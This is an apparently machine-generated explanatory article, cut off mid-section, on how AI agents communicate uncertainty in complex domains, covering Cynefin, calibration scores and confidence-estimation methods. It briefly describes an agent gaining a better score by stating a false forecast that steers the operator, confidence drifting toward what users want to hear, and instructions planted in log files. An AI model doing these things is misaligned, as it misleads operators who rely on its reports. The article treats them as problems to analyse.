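# How AI agents should communicate uncertainty when cause and effect are clear only in hindsight

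## Complex domains and the basic ideas of confidence

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools and responding to the results. For example, an agent asked why customers of an online shop cannot pay might read error logs, query a database, restart a program and check whether payments resume. Most current agents run on a large language model (LLM), a system trained to produce text. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026), a survey built on 120 papers, describes agents that also break goals into plans, keep a memory and exchange messages with other agents. An agent's trajectory is the whole sequence of its actions and observations on one task. The operator is the person who supervises the agent or acts on its reports.

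An agent has to tell its operator what is going on and how sure it is. This is fairly easy in settings where the same cause keeps producing the same effect, because past cases are a fair guide. It is harder in large computer systems, security incidents, hospital wards and markets, where so many parts interact that often nobody can say beforehand what an action will do, even if the explanation looks obvious a day later. A setting where people can work out cause and effect only after the event, and where the pattern may not repeat, is called a complex domain. Mistakes there can be serious. Lin and colleagues worry less that agents err than that they err early, confidently and irreversibly, before any check on the system can catch them.

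Management researchers have classified situations by how cause relates to effect, and statisticians have developed ways to test whether a forecaster's stated confidence is reliable. An agent in a complex domain needs both the classification and the tests.

### The Cynefin framework

The best-known way of sorting situations is the Cynefin framework (a Welsh word for "habitat", pronounced kuh-NEV-in). Dave Snowden began work on it at IBM in 1999 to help manage the company's knowledge. *The new dynamics of strategy* (Kurtz and Snowden, 2003) gave the first detailed account, and *A Leader's Framework for Decision Making* (Snowden and Boone, 2007) rewrote it for executives. The framework has four main domains, each with its own recommended order of steps. *Diagnostic Reasoning in Internal Medicine. Cynefin Framework Makes Sense of Clinical Complexity* (Corazza and Lenti, 2021) matched a hospital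 case to each domain.

| Domain | Cause and effect | Recommended response | Case from Corazza and Lenti |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear (earlier "known", then "simple") | Plain to everyone; they repeat | Sense, categorise, respond | A minor cut on a finger |
| Complicated (earlier "knowable") | Stable, but only experts can find them | Sense, analyse, respond | A woman of 23 with abdominal pain, diarrhoea and tender red nodules on her shins, which turns out to be Crohn's disease |
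| Complex | Coherent only in retrospect | Probe, sense, respond | A man of 78 who lives alone, with fever, low blood pressure and several chronic conditions |
| Chaotic | Nobody can perceive any in time | Act, sense, respond | An unconscious crash victim with a ruptured spleen |

A fifth area, disorder or confusion, covers situations that people cannot yet place.

In the clear domain, the job is to find the existing rule. A clerk who receives too small a loan payment looks up the terms of the loan and applies them. In the complicated domain, finding the answer takes expertise, as when a driver hears the engine knocking and needs a mechanic to say why. In both domains, somebody can in principle know the right answer before anyone acts.

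Kurtz and Snowden use the term "retrospective coherence" for patterns in the complex domain that people can perceive but not predict. Once a pattern has settled, the path to it looks logical, but many other patterns could have settled instead, and each would have looked just as logical afterwards. A procedure written from the last incident may therefore prepare people for something that will not happen again. Expert opinion has the same weakness because it rests on patterns that held in the past.

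The recommended approach in complex domains is therefore to "probe, sense, respond". A probe is a small, reversible action taken to learn how the system responds. Snowden and Boone describe such experiments as "safe to fail". Whoever runs the probe watches what happens, then strengthens the patterns they want and disrupts the others. Kurtz and Snowden illustrate this with a group of West Point graduates who had to run playtime at a kindergarten. The graduates prepared in advance by setting objectives and drawing up backup plans, but when they tried to order the children's play, the result was chaos. They then noticed that experienced teachers allow some freedom at the start and step in later to steady the games that are going well and break up the ones that are not.

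*Cynefin as Reference Framework to Facilitate Insight and Decision-Making in Complex Contexts* (Kempermann, 2017), written by a neuroscientist for biomedical researchers, distinguishes contexts by the order of understanding and action. In clear and complicated contexts, some understanding can come before action, whereas in a complex one the researcher must disturb the system to learn how its causes are arranged. Probes have drawbacks, so probing is one option among several, not an automatic response. A probe is meant to produce knowledge, while the emergency action that chaos calls for is meant to restore stability. For example, a trauma team stopping a haemorrhage is trying to stabilise the patient, and learning about the patient's diabetes has to wait.

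Putting a situation in the wrong domain does damage. Corazza and Lenti argue that doctors tend to treat complex patients as merely complicated ones, ordering test after test as if the illness were a sum of separate problems, which leads to overdiagnosis and waste. Snowden and Boone worry more about the clear domain, where long success makes people complacent, so they notice too late that the rule no longer fits.

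### A jet engine and an online shop

Snowden and Boone contrast a Ferrari with the Brazilian rainforest. A closer pair for agents is a jet engine and a shop's cloud service, a set of programs that run on rented computers and call one another over a network. The jet engine is complicated. It has thousands of parts and takes years to understand, but an engineer can take it apart and put it back together, and a worn bearing will produce much the same vibration in March as it did in January.

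Now suppose that a developer at the shop changes one setting so that the checkout program waits half a second, instead of two seconds, for an answer from the stock database. The aim is to show customers errors sooner. On a quiet morning the database answers in 0.2 seconds and nothing goes wrong. By the evening rush, answers take 0.6 seconds. Every request from the checkout program times out just before the answer arrives, and the program retries up to three times, so 1,000 requests a second can become 4,000. The extra load slows the database further. The login program, which nobody has changed, relies on the same database, and the first alarm is that customers cannot log in.

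After a login failure, an engineer who uses root cause analysis to trace the symptoms back to the fault will find the changed setting and wonder how anyone missed it. Before the failure, the change would have looked to the same engineer like a harmless edit to a program unrelated to logins.

Several properties prevent prediction here. One is feedback, as when slow answers cause retries and retries cause slow answers. *Beyond the limits of knowledge*, a report by Judge, Elahi and colleagues for the engineering-safety programme Engineering X, holds that such feedback loops rule out any clear line from one cause to one effect, and that effects in complex systems usually have several interacting causes. Delay also makes the cause harder to identify, because other people make edits in the hours between the original edit and the alarm, and any of these could seem to be the cause.

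The parts also change. Software adds servers when traffic rises, engineers release new versions, and the same edit might do nothing a month later. Judge and colleagues argue that a complex system would be unlikely to develop the same way twice even if it could be returned to the same starting conditions. Finally, people react to the forecast. Kurtz and Snowden write that "every intervention is also a diagnostic, and every diagnostic an intervention". For example, if the shop warns that checkout may fail at eight o'clock, some customers will hurry to buy before eight and bring the overload forward.

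A cascade like the one in the invented shop example is plausible. Judge and colleagues describe a power cut in August 2019 that began with a lightning strike and affected over a million users in England. The failure spread from the electricity grid to railways, hospitals, water supplies, oil refineries and airports. Two large power stations shut down, but the combined loss from many small generators on the local networks may have been larger. The country had moved towards small generators over the preceding decade, while some operating practices and software still dated from when the grid was mostly centralised.

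Judge and colleagues think that people can still often anticipate the broad direction of change in a complex system by looking at it as a whole. An agent at the shop could say with good reason that retries will make any overload worse, but not that this particular edit will stop people logging in tonight.

### How far to trust the sorting

The main objection to Cynefin is that hardly anybody has tested it. Lund University's *The Cynefin Framework*, a course page, reports the complaint that the framework rests mostly on anecdote and has no strong theoretical foundation. The page adds that people may accept the definitions of the domains and still doubt that the recommended response works in each. Snowden and Boone's evidence does consist of stories, among them eBay, YouTube and the Post-it Note. They sorted these stories into domains when the outcomes were already known, which makes them awkward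 evidence for a theory about the limits of hindsight.

Sorting situations into these domains is also imprecise. Snowden and Boone count the improvised repair in the film *Apollo 13* as complex, but it could as easily be called complicated, since experts worked out an answer from a fixed set of parts. Their opening example is a deputy police chief who faced all four domains at once after a mass murder in 1993. Kempermann associates "known unknowns" with complex contexts, whereas Snowden and Boone use that phrase for complicated contexts and "unknown unknowns" for complex ones. *Sustainable collaboration on complex problems*, a 2023 article by someone who had worked on major projects, says the complicated and complex domains "overlap confusingly" in practice. *Understanding the processes involved in sepsis recognition across clinical contexts* (2026) reports that nurses' reasoning about sepsis,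 a life-threatening response to infection, often stayed in one domain only for a while. Corazza and Lenti, who like the framework, concede that its domains are not strictly separate, that it offers no concrete clinical solutions, and that medicine still lacks an accepted score for how complex a patient is.

Cynefin's defenders mostly reply that critics are asking for the wrong thing. Kurtz and Snowden place the framework's value more in its effect on the people who use it than in empirical verification. If one group files "the influence of the Internet on globalization" under complex and another files it under knowable, they say, both groups learn something about their own perspectives. *Typology or taxonomy*, a post from Snowden's firm Cognitive Edge, calls Cynefin a conceptual framework whose dimensions come from natural science. Nobody derived the domains by collecting situations and looking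 for clusters. *The ontology word*, from the Cynefin Company, adds that many systems really are ambiguous and that forcing them into tidy categories is a potentially catastrophic mistake.

This is a fair answer for a workshop. But the claim that the framework "helps people decide" could be tested by giving it to some groups and a different exercise to others, whereas Kurtz and Snowden support it with the surprise that participants expressed in their own sessions. The defence also applies less to an agent than to a committee, because the benefit comes from people arguing over where to put things, and an agent sorting an incident alone has nobody to argue with. The distinction between complicated and complex does seem solid. Judge and colleagues draw much the same distinction for engineered infrastructure, though the labels around it differ.

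Statisticians also use the framework. In *Cynefin, Statistics and Decision Analysis* (2012), French values it as a guide to which methods of analysis suit which context. In *Bayesian Statistics in Scientific Induction* (2025), French relates the quality of uncertainty to how well people know cause and effect, and says that probabilities cannot model all uncertainty. There is a separate dispute over whether a probability means much in a complex domain. The standard measures of confidence depend on the agent stating a probability.

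### Scoring a stated confidence

Confidence is the probability an agent assigns to its answer, diagnosis or task turning out right. An agent is calibrated when this probability matches how often it is right, so about 80% of the claims it states at 80% confidence should hold. If c is the stated confidence and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, calibration requires Pr(y = 1 | c = p) = p for every value p that the agent uses.

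Say that an agent diagnoses ten faults at the shop, states 80% each time, and gets six right. It is overconfident, by a gap of 0.80 − 0.60 = 0.20. Real agents state many different values, so the usual measure, expected calibration error (ECE), groups claims of similar confidence into bins and averages the gaps, giving fuller bins more weight:

ECE = Σ (nₖ / n) × |aₖ − cₖ|

Here nₖ is the number of claims in bin k, aₖ is the share of them that were right, cₖ is their average confidence, and n is the total number of claims. With all ten claims in one bin, the ECE is 0.20.

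The Brier score is calculated by taking (c − y)² for each claim and averaging the results, so lower is better. Each of the six right diagnoses adds (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 to the total and each of the four wrong ones adds (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64, which gives a score of (0.24 + 2.56) / 10 = 0.28.

If the agent had said 60% every time, its ECE would have improved to 0 and its Brier score to 0.24. Yet the operator would hardly be better off, because a constant 60% doesn't show which four diagnoses to distrust. Lin and colleagues make the general point that a constant forecast can be perfectly calibrated without indicating which predictions are more likely to be correct.

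The missing quality is discrimination, or how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. A common measure is AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1. Suppose the agent now says 80% for five of the diagnoses, of which four are right, and 40% for the other five, of which two are right.

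| Stated confidence, six of ten right | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% every time | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.50 |
| 60% every time | 0 | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| 80% for five, 40% for five | 0 | 0.20 | 0.71 |

The last two rows have the same ECE but different Brier scores. The Brier score adds a penalty for miscalibration to a term that depends only on how often the agent is right (here 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24), then subtracts a credit for separating easy cases from hard ones. Stating 80% throughout adds a penalty of 0.04. Stating 60% throughout brings no penalty and no credit. The mixed forecast gets a credit of 0.04. The Brier score is also "strictly proper", which means that an agent gets the best expected score only by stating the probability it actually holds.

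Ten cases are weak evidence, though, because an agent that really was right 80% of the time would still have about a 12% chance of getting six or fewer right. Larger samples help, but Lin and colleagues warn that ECE also depends on the number and width of the bins, enough to change which method scores best. Complex domains also rarely provide large samples of comparable cases.

### Chance, ambiguity and lack of knowledge

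A well-calibrated confidence estimate of 50% can still leave the operator unsure what to do next, because an agent can be unsure for different reasons. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from chance or ambiguity in the task itself. For example, the operator's instruction to "clean up the old orders" could mean archive or delete them. Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge, and more data or computation could in principle reduce it. For example, if the agent does not know which version of the database the shop runs, it can check.

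The textbook way to separate them uses a set of models that all fit the data so far, and measures uncertainty as entropy, in bits:

total uncertainty = average uncertainty within each model + disagreement between models

The uncertainty within each model is aleatoric, and the disagreement between models is epistemic. If two equally credible models of the shop's outage each give even odds between a database fault and a network fault, their average forecast is 50:50, or one bit of uncertainty, and all of it is aleatoric. If one model instead gives a 100% probability to the database and the other gives 100% to the network, the agent would report the same 50:50 average, but the one bit of uncertainty would be entirely epistemic.

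Lin and colleagues point out that this calculation fails for a deployed language model. With only one model, the disagreement term is always zero, so the formula attributes all uncertainty to chance, even where the model lacks a fact. Researchers therefore use substitutes, such as small ensembles of variants of the same model.

The distinction matters because the remedies differ. An agent has reason to ask the operator what they meant when a request is ambiguous, and to look up a missing fact or hand over, which means passing the decision to a person. The line between chance and missing knowledge is also less clear for agents, because their tools return noisy or out-of-date readings. These errors look like chance to the agent, but it can remove some of them by querying the tool again or checking another source. In a complex domain, a missing fact may not be in any document or known to any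 expert. Nobody at the shop knows what the shorter wait will do during the evening rush, and the agent may be able to find out only by changing the setting for a few customers and watching what happens.

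## What a probability can mean when the causes are not yet known

A contestant's 80% confidence is easy to interpret in a quiz because the questions resemble earlier ones, the right answer is among the options, the contestant's response doesn't change which answer is right, and the quizmaster already has the answer. An agent working on an outage at the online shop may have none of these advantages. It can still state a probability, but the number is harder to justify.

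### Past cases and the new case

Suppose the agent has diagnosed 100 earlier outages and got 80 right. If it says tonight's diagnosis has an 80% chance of being right, it assumes that tonight's outage comes from the same mix of cases as the earlier ones. Statisticians call cases exchangeable if shuffling their order would not change any of the probabilities, as with marbles drawn from a well-mixed bag. Outages often aren't exchangeable, because engineers repair the faults they find. Familiar causes become less common, so the next outage is more likely than the earlier ones to have a cause that nobody has seen.

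The agent could compare tonight's outage only with similar ones, but that leaves fewer cases, and deciding which outages are similar already requires some idea of the cause.

Exchangeability can also fail inside a single task. Conformal prediction outputs a set of answers, such as three possible causes, and guarantees that these sets contain the right answer at a chosen rate, say 90% of the time. The guarantee assumes exchangeable cases, but Lin and colleagues point out that an agent's steps break this assumption because each one depends on the steps before it. If the agent restarts a program at step five, the logs it reads at step six come from a system it has altered.

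### A cause missing from the list

Suppose the agent considers three causes of the login failure and divides 100% among them, but the real cause is a fourth, the shortened wait in the checkout program. Every figure is then too high, and moving percentages among the three would not have helped. A more careful agent might reserve 30% for causes it has not thought of and reduce the other figures in proportion.

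| Possible cause | Everything divided among three | 30% held back |
|---|---|---|
| Fault in the database itself | 50% | 35% |
| Network fault | 30% | 21% |
| Malicious traffic | 20% | 14% |
| Something not on the list | 0% | 30% |
| Total squared error if the cause is not on the list | 1.38 | 0.68 |
| Total squared error if the cause is the database | 0.38 | 0.58 |

Holding back 30% for unlisted causes worsens the agent's score slightly when the list is complete, but improves it much more when the actual cause is missing. If the agent's relative odds for the three listed causes are right, the average score improves as long as unlisted causes account for more than 15% of outages. The agent can estimate that share by checking how often its first list omitted the final explanation of a past incident, although this again treats past cases as a guide.

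New evidence can make an incomplete list worse. Suppose the agent now finds that the database is answering every request correctly, only slightly too late for the checkout program. This finding would be unlikely under any of the three listed causes, with a probability of 2% given a database fault, 1% given a network fault and 0.1% given malicious traffic. Bayes' rule multiplies each starting figure by the matching probability and rescales the results to add up to 100%:

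database = (0.5 × 0.02) / (0.5 × 0.02 + 0.3 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.001) = 0.010 / 0.0132 ≈ 76%

The agent's confidence that the database is the cause rises from 50% to 76% on evidence that fits none of its explanations. The denominator shows that the finding had only a 1.3% chance under the whole list, but rescaling the probabilities to add up to 100% hides this warning. A small denominator doesn't prove that a cause is missing, since any sufficiently detailed log is improbable. The agent would have to compare the denominator with the values that similar logs usually produce. Reserving 30% for unidentified causes doesn't fully solve the problem either, because nobody can say how probable a log is under such a cause.

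Often somebody knows the missing cause. Judge and colleagues use the term "unknown known" for knowledge that exists somewhere in a system but does not reach the people making the decision. One of their cases is the Fukushima nuclear accident of 2011, which an inquiry by Japan's parliament said "could and should have been foreseen and prevented". Judge and colleagues acknowledge that hindsight can distort such cases. Still, the developer who shortened the wait at the shop knows about the edit, so asking what people have changed this week may help more than refining the three percentages.

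### Forecasts that change the outcome

A forecast can also change what it predicts. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) gives a simplified example from the Covid-19 pandemic in which every possible forecast is wrong. Officials impose social distancing if the forecast probability of many infections is above 50%, and distancing always works. If the forecast is 90%, officials act and infections stay low, so the right figure is 0%. If the forecast is 20%, they do nothing and infections soar, so the right figure is 100%.

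The solution is to give a separate forecast for each action. For example, the agent could say that checkout has a 70% chance of failing tonight if nobody acts and a 10% chance if the operator adds servers. Boeken and colleagues prove that this guarantees a correct forecast only if the forecast affects the outcome solely through the stated action and no hidden factor influences both the action and the outcome. The guarantee no longer holds if customers also see the warning and rush to buy.

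Even where a correct forecast exists, ordinary scoring rules can reward a false one. Suppose the shop will certainly stay down without a restart, and a restart has a 50% chance of reviving it. If the agent reports this honestly, the operator restarts and the agent's expected Brier score is 0.25. If the agent instead says that a restart has no chance, the operator doesn't restart, the shop stays down as forecast, and the agent gets a perfect score of 0. One remedy, from Boeken and colleagues, combines a score for the operator's outcome with a suitably scaled score for accuracy.

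### Outcomes that nobody can score

Some forecasts never get a clear result. During the outage, engineers might restart the database, reverse two edits and wait for the evening rush to end. If logins then recover, nobody can be sure which of these fixed them, so nobody can say whether the agent's 50% estimate that the database was the cause was a good one.

We can still check whether an agent's probabilities are consistent with each other. Suppose an agent gives a 60% probability that there is a database fault and, when asked separately, a 55% probability that there isn't. If it bet on these figures, it would pay 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if there is a fault and 55 cents for a ticket worth $1 if there isn't. It would spend $1.15 on the two tickets and get back $1 in either case, losing 15 cents. A set of bets that guarantees a loss is called a Dutch book.

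*Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) asked language models for the probabilities of events generated from stock returns and calculated the largest profit a bettor could guarantee by betting against them. The forecasts were substantially incoherent, more so when the events had richer logical relationships. Irrelevant details could increase the incoherence tenfold. But coherence alone proves little, since the shop agent's 50%, 30% and 20% were coherent.

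### The forecasters' case for a number

Forecasters tend to say that one can always give a probability, and that a long enough record of scores makes it possible to identify a bad forecaster. AI systems have recently become very good at forecasting. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compares ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI bots on the forecasting platform Metaculus. The professionals' lead fell from 20.03 points per question in the second quarter of 2025 to 1.25 in spring 2026 and 0.26 in summer 2026, with the summer gap well within chance (p = 0.935). Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot in the summer contest.

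Other comparisons give similar results. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that AI systems forecast about as well as superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records. The institute last collected the superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so its comparison relies on extrapolation.

These contests cover questions with a clear resolution date. Typical examples from the spring contest were how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter and whether OpenAI would file for a stock market listing before March 15. Metaculus also excluded from its comparison any question that it had annulled or that had resolution problems. That is reasonable in a contest, but it removes a kind of case that is common in complex domains. Metaculus also told its own bots that good forecasters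 give extra weight to the status quo because "the world changes slowly most of the time", but people usually call an agent to an outage because something has just changed quickly.

In *ForecastBench-Sim*, Lee, Merrill and colleagues (2026) tested forecasts in simulated worlds, where the true probabilities are available. They paused each simulation, gave 24 language models a written report on it, and asked for forecasts. They then replayed the simulation 1,000 times from the same point with different random events. If something happened in 300 of the replays, its true probability was about 30%, and a forecast of 70% got a Brier-style score of (0.7 − 0.3)² = 0.16.

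The hardest world was FreeCiv, a strategy game with five competing civilisations. On questions with true probabilities between 5% and 95%, the models averaged 0.141, a typical error of about 38 percentage points. The best model scored 0.103. A base rate, taken from how often the same thing happened in other games, scored 0.074, better than every model. The models did better in a city simulator, where 17 of the 24 beat the base rate.

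The FreeCiv result probably makes the models look worse than they are. Lee and colleagues asked for the lowest reasoning settings where they could, and the reports left out part of the state of the game. The base rate also came from other games played under the same rules, and such comparable cases are rare in complex domains. But missing information doesn't fully explain the models' poor performance. In an epidemic simulator, only 7 of the 24 models beat a standard set of disease equations that used only the report.

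Two of the errors matter for an agent that issues warnings. The models overestimated the probability of rare events. In the city simulator, their average forecasts for events with an average true probability of 1.5% ranged from 5% to 30%. The models also underestimated how far quantities could grow. In FreeCiv, 150 turns ahead, they gave at most a 25% chance to outcomes above a certain level, but 55.8% of outcomes were above it. For historical US measles figures, 82.3% of outcomes were above the equivalent level at 20 weeks.

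Forecasts about the effects of actions are less well tested. When Lee and colleagues told models a true fact about the later course of a FreeCiv game, the models usually moved their forecasts in the right direction but often by the wrong amount. In the epidemic simulator, all 23 models in the vaccination comparison did better than a forecast that ignored the vaccine. An older model, Claude Opus 4.5, did worse in a small pilot in the June version of *ForecastBench-Sim* (2026). Its forecasts became much less accurate when the experimenters changed a civilisation's form of government, but a dummy condition made almost no difference.

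Conditional questions ask what will happen if something else does. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute think AI is still worse at these questions than top superforecasters. It also distinguishes them from causal questions. At the shop, outages in which engineers restart the database may last longer than others because engineers restart it only when an outage is severe. An agent that sees a restart could correctly forecast a long outage but wrongly conclude that restarting prolongs outages.

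### Judgements that do not fit a percentage

*Beyond Quantification* (Delacroix, Robinson and colleagues, 2025) argues that many important doubts in professional work resist quantification. Its main example is a patient who keeps returning with vague, changing complaints that might indicate domestic abuse. An AI system could give a probability for each medical condition, but the doctor must also decide whether to ask about abuse, given the risks of disclosure, and what to put in the record. The paper calls this hermeneutic uncertainty, where people can legitimately interpret the same situation in different ways and more data may not settle the question.

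They suggest that the system should remind the doctor to consider family circumstances and allow more time for the patient's own account. Doctors, ethicists and patient advocates would decide together when these reminders should appear and how to word them.

This argument is more convincing for decisions than for causes. A percentage cannot settle whether to ask the patient about abuse, because that depends partly on values. But whether somebody is hurting the patient is a question of fact, and a doctor who thinks it 60% likely has reason to act differently from one who thinks it 5% likely. Delacroix and colleagues also report no trial of their proposal. If the system gives only a prompt, it is harder to check later whether the prompt was justified. An agent at the shop could reasonably give a probability that a restart will charge some customers twice, then leave the operator to decide whether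 that would be worse than ten more minutes of lost sales.

### Ranges, scenarios and tolerable choices

A third group of approaches uses several scenarios or a range of probabilities instead of a single probability. Decision-making under deep uncertainty is a family of methods for situations where people don't know, or can't agree on, the probabilities or even how the system works. Analysts set out several scenarios and look for a choice that does tolerably in all of them. A related approach, imprecise probability, gives a range such as 50–80%.

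Suppose that restarting the database costs the shop 5 minutes of sales if the database is at fault and 60 minutes if it isn't, because the engineers then have to start again. Switching to a basic standby checkout costs 20 minutes whatever the cause. If p is the probability of a database fault, the expected cost of restarting is:

5p + 60(1 − p) = 60 − 55p minutes

Restarting is therefore better only if p is above about 73%. An agent that estimates p at 80% would restart, with an expected loss of 16 minutes. If the agent can only narrow p to 50–80%, the expected loss from restarting is between 16 and 32.5 minutes, so the range does not settle the choice. Using the standby checkout can turn out at most 15 minutes worse than restarting, while restarting can turn out 40 minutes worse than using the standby. A cautious operator would choose the standby, which also works if the real cause is missing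 from the list.

Restarting makes sense above 73%, so a range of 75–90% would have favoured it at every value. Imprecision matters only when the range crosses that break-even point. An operator may therefore find the break-even point more helpful than the agent's best estimate alone.

An agent that gives a range still has to estimate the endpoints, and a range of 0–100% is never wrong but gives the operator no information. An operator who always guards against the worst case might switch to the standby checkout at every alarm. A set of scenarios can also omit the real cause, just as a list of hypotheses can. Judge and colleagues recommend scenarios and storytelling as ways to prepare for disruption and decide which early warnings to watch for. Their evidence comes from case studies, which don't show whether people who use scenarios make better decisions than people who use forecasts.

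### Where an agent's uncertainty comes from

To reduce its uncertainty, an agent needs some idea of what causes it. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025) argue in *Position* that the classical division into chance and lack of knowledge gives limited help, and show that researchers define the two kinds in contradictory ways. If one model assigns a probability of 1 to a database fault and another assigns a probability of 1 to a network fault, researchers who measure lack of knowledge by disagreement between models would say it is at its maximum, while those who count the explanations still possible would say it is close to its minimum, since only two remain.

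The two kinds of uncertainty have also been hard to measure separately. Kirchhof and colleagues cite experiments with a wide range of methods in which estimates of the two had rank correlations between 0.8 and 0.999, so the estimates were capturing nearly the same thing.

The uncertainty in an ambiguous request seems irreducible when a system must answer at once, but an agent that can ask a question can reduce it. If the user doesn't know the answer either, the uncertainty may become irreducible again. Kirchhof and colleagues therefore want researchers to treat underspecification, where the user has left out information or not fully defined the task, as a subject of its own. They accept that the classical terms remain useful in training, and that numbers work better than explanations when another automated system receives the output. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in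 LLM Agents* (2026) adds that agents tend to be overconfident, which makes their uncertainty a less reliable guide to when they should ask.

Lin and colleagues keep the two classical kinds of uncertainty and add three that arise from the way agents work. Each of the five needs a different remedy.

| Source of uncertainty | Example at the shop | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The request | "Clean up the old orders" could mean archive or delete | Ask for clarification |
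| The agent's knowledge | The agent's information about the database version is out of date | Look it up or hand over |
| Tools and environment | Two monitoring tools show different error rates | Repeat the query or check another source |
| Accumulated error | The agent misread a time in the first log and built its diagnosis on it | Replan, undo the steps or intervene early |
| Other agents | Three agents agree on a network fault because they share the same flaw | Weigh the claims, bring in an arbiter or keep the dissenting view |

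This list is more practical than the two-way split because it connects each doubt to something the agent can do. The wrong remedy can add false confidence. For example, if three agents run on the same model, a fourth copy may repeat their mistake.

The listed remedies help less when nobody yet knows the cause, because the agent has nothing to look up and the operator may know no more than the agent does. The agent may then have to probe, which the list omits.

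## How an agent estimates its own confidence over a long task

While an agent is partway through a task, its operator wants to know how likely it is to finish successfully, given everything that has happened so far. Eight steps into the shop's outage, for example, the operator wants to know how likely it is that customers will be able to log in again by the time the agent stops. An agent can often judge its next action more easily, such as whether a query will return the right log, but that action can succeed even if the task eventually fails.

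The choice of method depends partly on how much of the model a company can access. A company that rents a model over the internet may see only the text it produces, while one that runs the model itself can also read the probabilities and internal values behind the text. Some methods also need records of finished tasks with known outcomes.

### Asking the model for a number

The simplest method is to give the model the task and the history so far and prompt it to write down the probability that the task will succeed. Lin and colleagues note that this works with any model and adds only about a line of text per step. The model can also make an estimate before it starts work. In *Blind Spots* (2026), a comparison of small and large models on command-line tasks, each model gave five estimates after reading only the task instruction, and the experimenters averaged them.

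A model produces its stated confidence in much the same way as the rest of its text, which can make the number unreliable. Lin and colleagues report that models favour high, round numbers and that training on human preferences can strengthen this habit. The number can also shift towards what the user seems to want to hear. In a security incident, an attacker who plants instructions in a log file might influence both the agent's action and its reported confidence.

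In long tasks, agents' stated confidence is often far too high. *Last Step Matters* (2026) reports that stated confidence averaged 77% halfway through, although only 31% of the trajectories succeeded. By the end, average confidence had fallen to 65% and the expected calibration error (ECE) had fallen from 0.46 to 0.34, which is still large.

### Comparing several answers

Another method that needs only text is to ask the same question several times and see whether the answers agree. Semantic entropy compares their meanings instead of their wording. Suppose the shop's agent diagnoses the outage ten times, with some randomness in how it generates each answer. A second model checks each pair of answers and puts them in the same group if each implies the other. Six answers blame the database in various words, three blame the network and one blames malicious traffic. If pᵢ is the share of answers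 in group i, the entropy is:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ = −(0.6 log₂ 0.6 + 0.3 log₂ 0.3 + 0.1 log₂ 0.1) ≈ 1.30 bits

Ten answers with the same meaning would give an entropy of 0 bits, and ten different diagnoses would give 3.32 bits. Comparing exact wording could also give 3.32 bits here, because six people can blame a database in six different sentences.

Samples can agree on a wrong answer. If the agent blames the database ten times out of ten, the entropy is zero, even though the real cause is the shortened wait in the checkout program. Lin and colleagues add that meaning is harder to compare for actions than for sentences. Two differently written database queries may return the same rows, while the same command may have a different effect once the system has changed. Sampling also takes a lot of computation, since ten samples at each of 20 steps means 200 generations. And an agent cannot safely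 repeat a trajectory that sends emails or deletes files just to test its consistency.

When a task is safe to repeat, the agent can run it several times and compare whole trajectories. In *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence*, Bouchard and Chauhan (2026) tested this on four sets of tool-use tasks, three of them simulated customer service. Five models each completed every task once, then produced three more trajectories per task for comparison. One measure divides the number of action types that two trajectories share by the number that appear in either. If one trajectory reads logs, queries the database and restarts it, and another does only the first two, their agreement is 2/3. Another measure uses a separate model to judge whether the two trajectories reached the same outcome.

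These two measures usually ranked highest among the agreement scores, and agreement was often the best type of method overall. Among the methods that need little compute, asking the model to assess its finished trajectory was the strongest in most settings. But Bouchard and Chauhan found that no type of method was reliable for every model and dataset. Some sets had as few as 50 tasks, so many of the differences between scores could be due to chance.

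### Token probabilities and internal states

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and assigns a probability to each one it chooses. Multiplying these gives the probability of the whole text, but this penalises longer texts. If every token has a probability of 0.9, a five-token command scores 0.59 and a 20-token command scores 0.12. The usual correction is the geometric mean of the token probabilities, which is 0.9 for both commands.

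A confidence estimate based on the probabilities of an answer's tokens partly reflects how predictable the wording was. For example, a model may split probability between "restart" and "reboot", which lowers the estimate even though both words describe the same action. One way to avoid this is to show the model its own answer, ask whether it is true, and measure the probability it gives to the token "True".

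A long task also requires a way to combine the scores from different steps. Bouchard and Chauhan tried using the first step's score, the last step's score, the average and the minimum. For the model Qwen3.5-9B on telecom support tasks, the probability of the first action had an AUROC of 0.23, much worse than guessing, while the average over all actions had an AUROC of 0.73. The pattern was different for other models, so a builder cannot pick a rule without testing it on the model and task it will be used for.

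Token probabilities can still contain information that an agent's stated confidence lacks. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (Hathidara, 2026) tested an older model, Qwen2.5-7B, in three simulated environments. Before any special training, the spread of the model's token probabilities predicted success better than its stated confidence, which had an AUROC between 0.46 and 0.58. But a predictor using only the step number and output length had an AUROC between 0.79 and 0.86.

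Longer attempts fail more often, so any score that falls with each step can seem to predict failure. Hathidara points out that confidence can separate successes from failures because some tasks are easier, because the attempt is near its end, or because the attempt is going well. An operator deciding whether to stop one attempt and start another needs to know how well the current one is going.

Engineers can also train a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's hidden states, which are the values the model computes on the way to choosing a token. (This kind of probe is unrelated to the small experimental actions of the Cynefin framework.) The classifier learns from past answers that people have marked right or wrong, and it outputs the probability that an answer is right. It takes little enough computation to run at every step, but it needs access to the hidden states, which many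 commercial models don't offer. In their survey, Lin and colleagues found no study that tested whether a classifier trained on factual questions also works for actions in long tasks.

### Why step confidence does not give task confidence

If an agent has a confidence for each step, it is tempting to multiply them. Twenty steps at 95% each would give:

0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36

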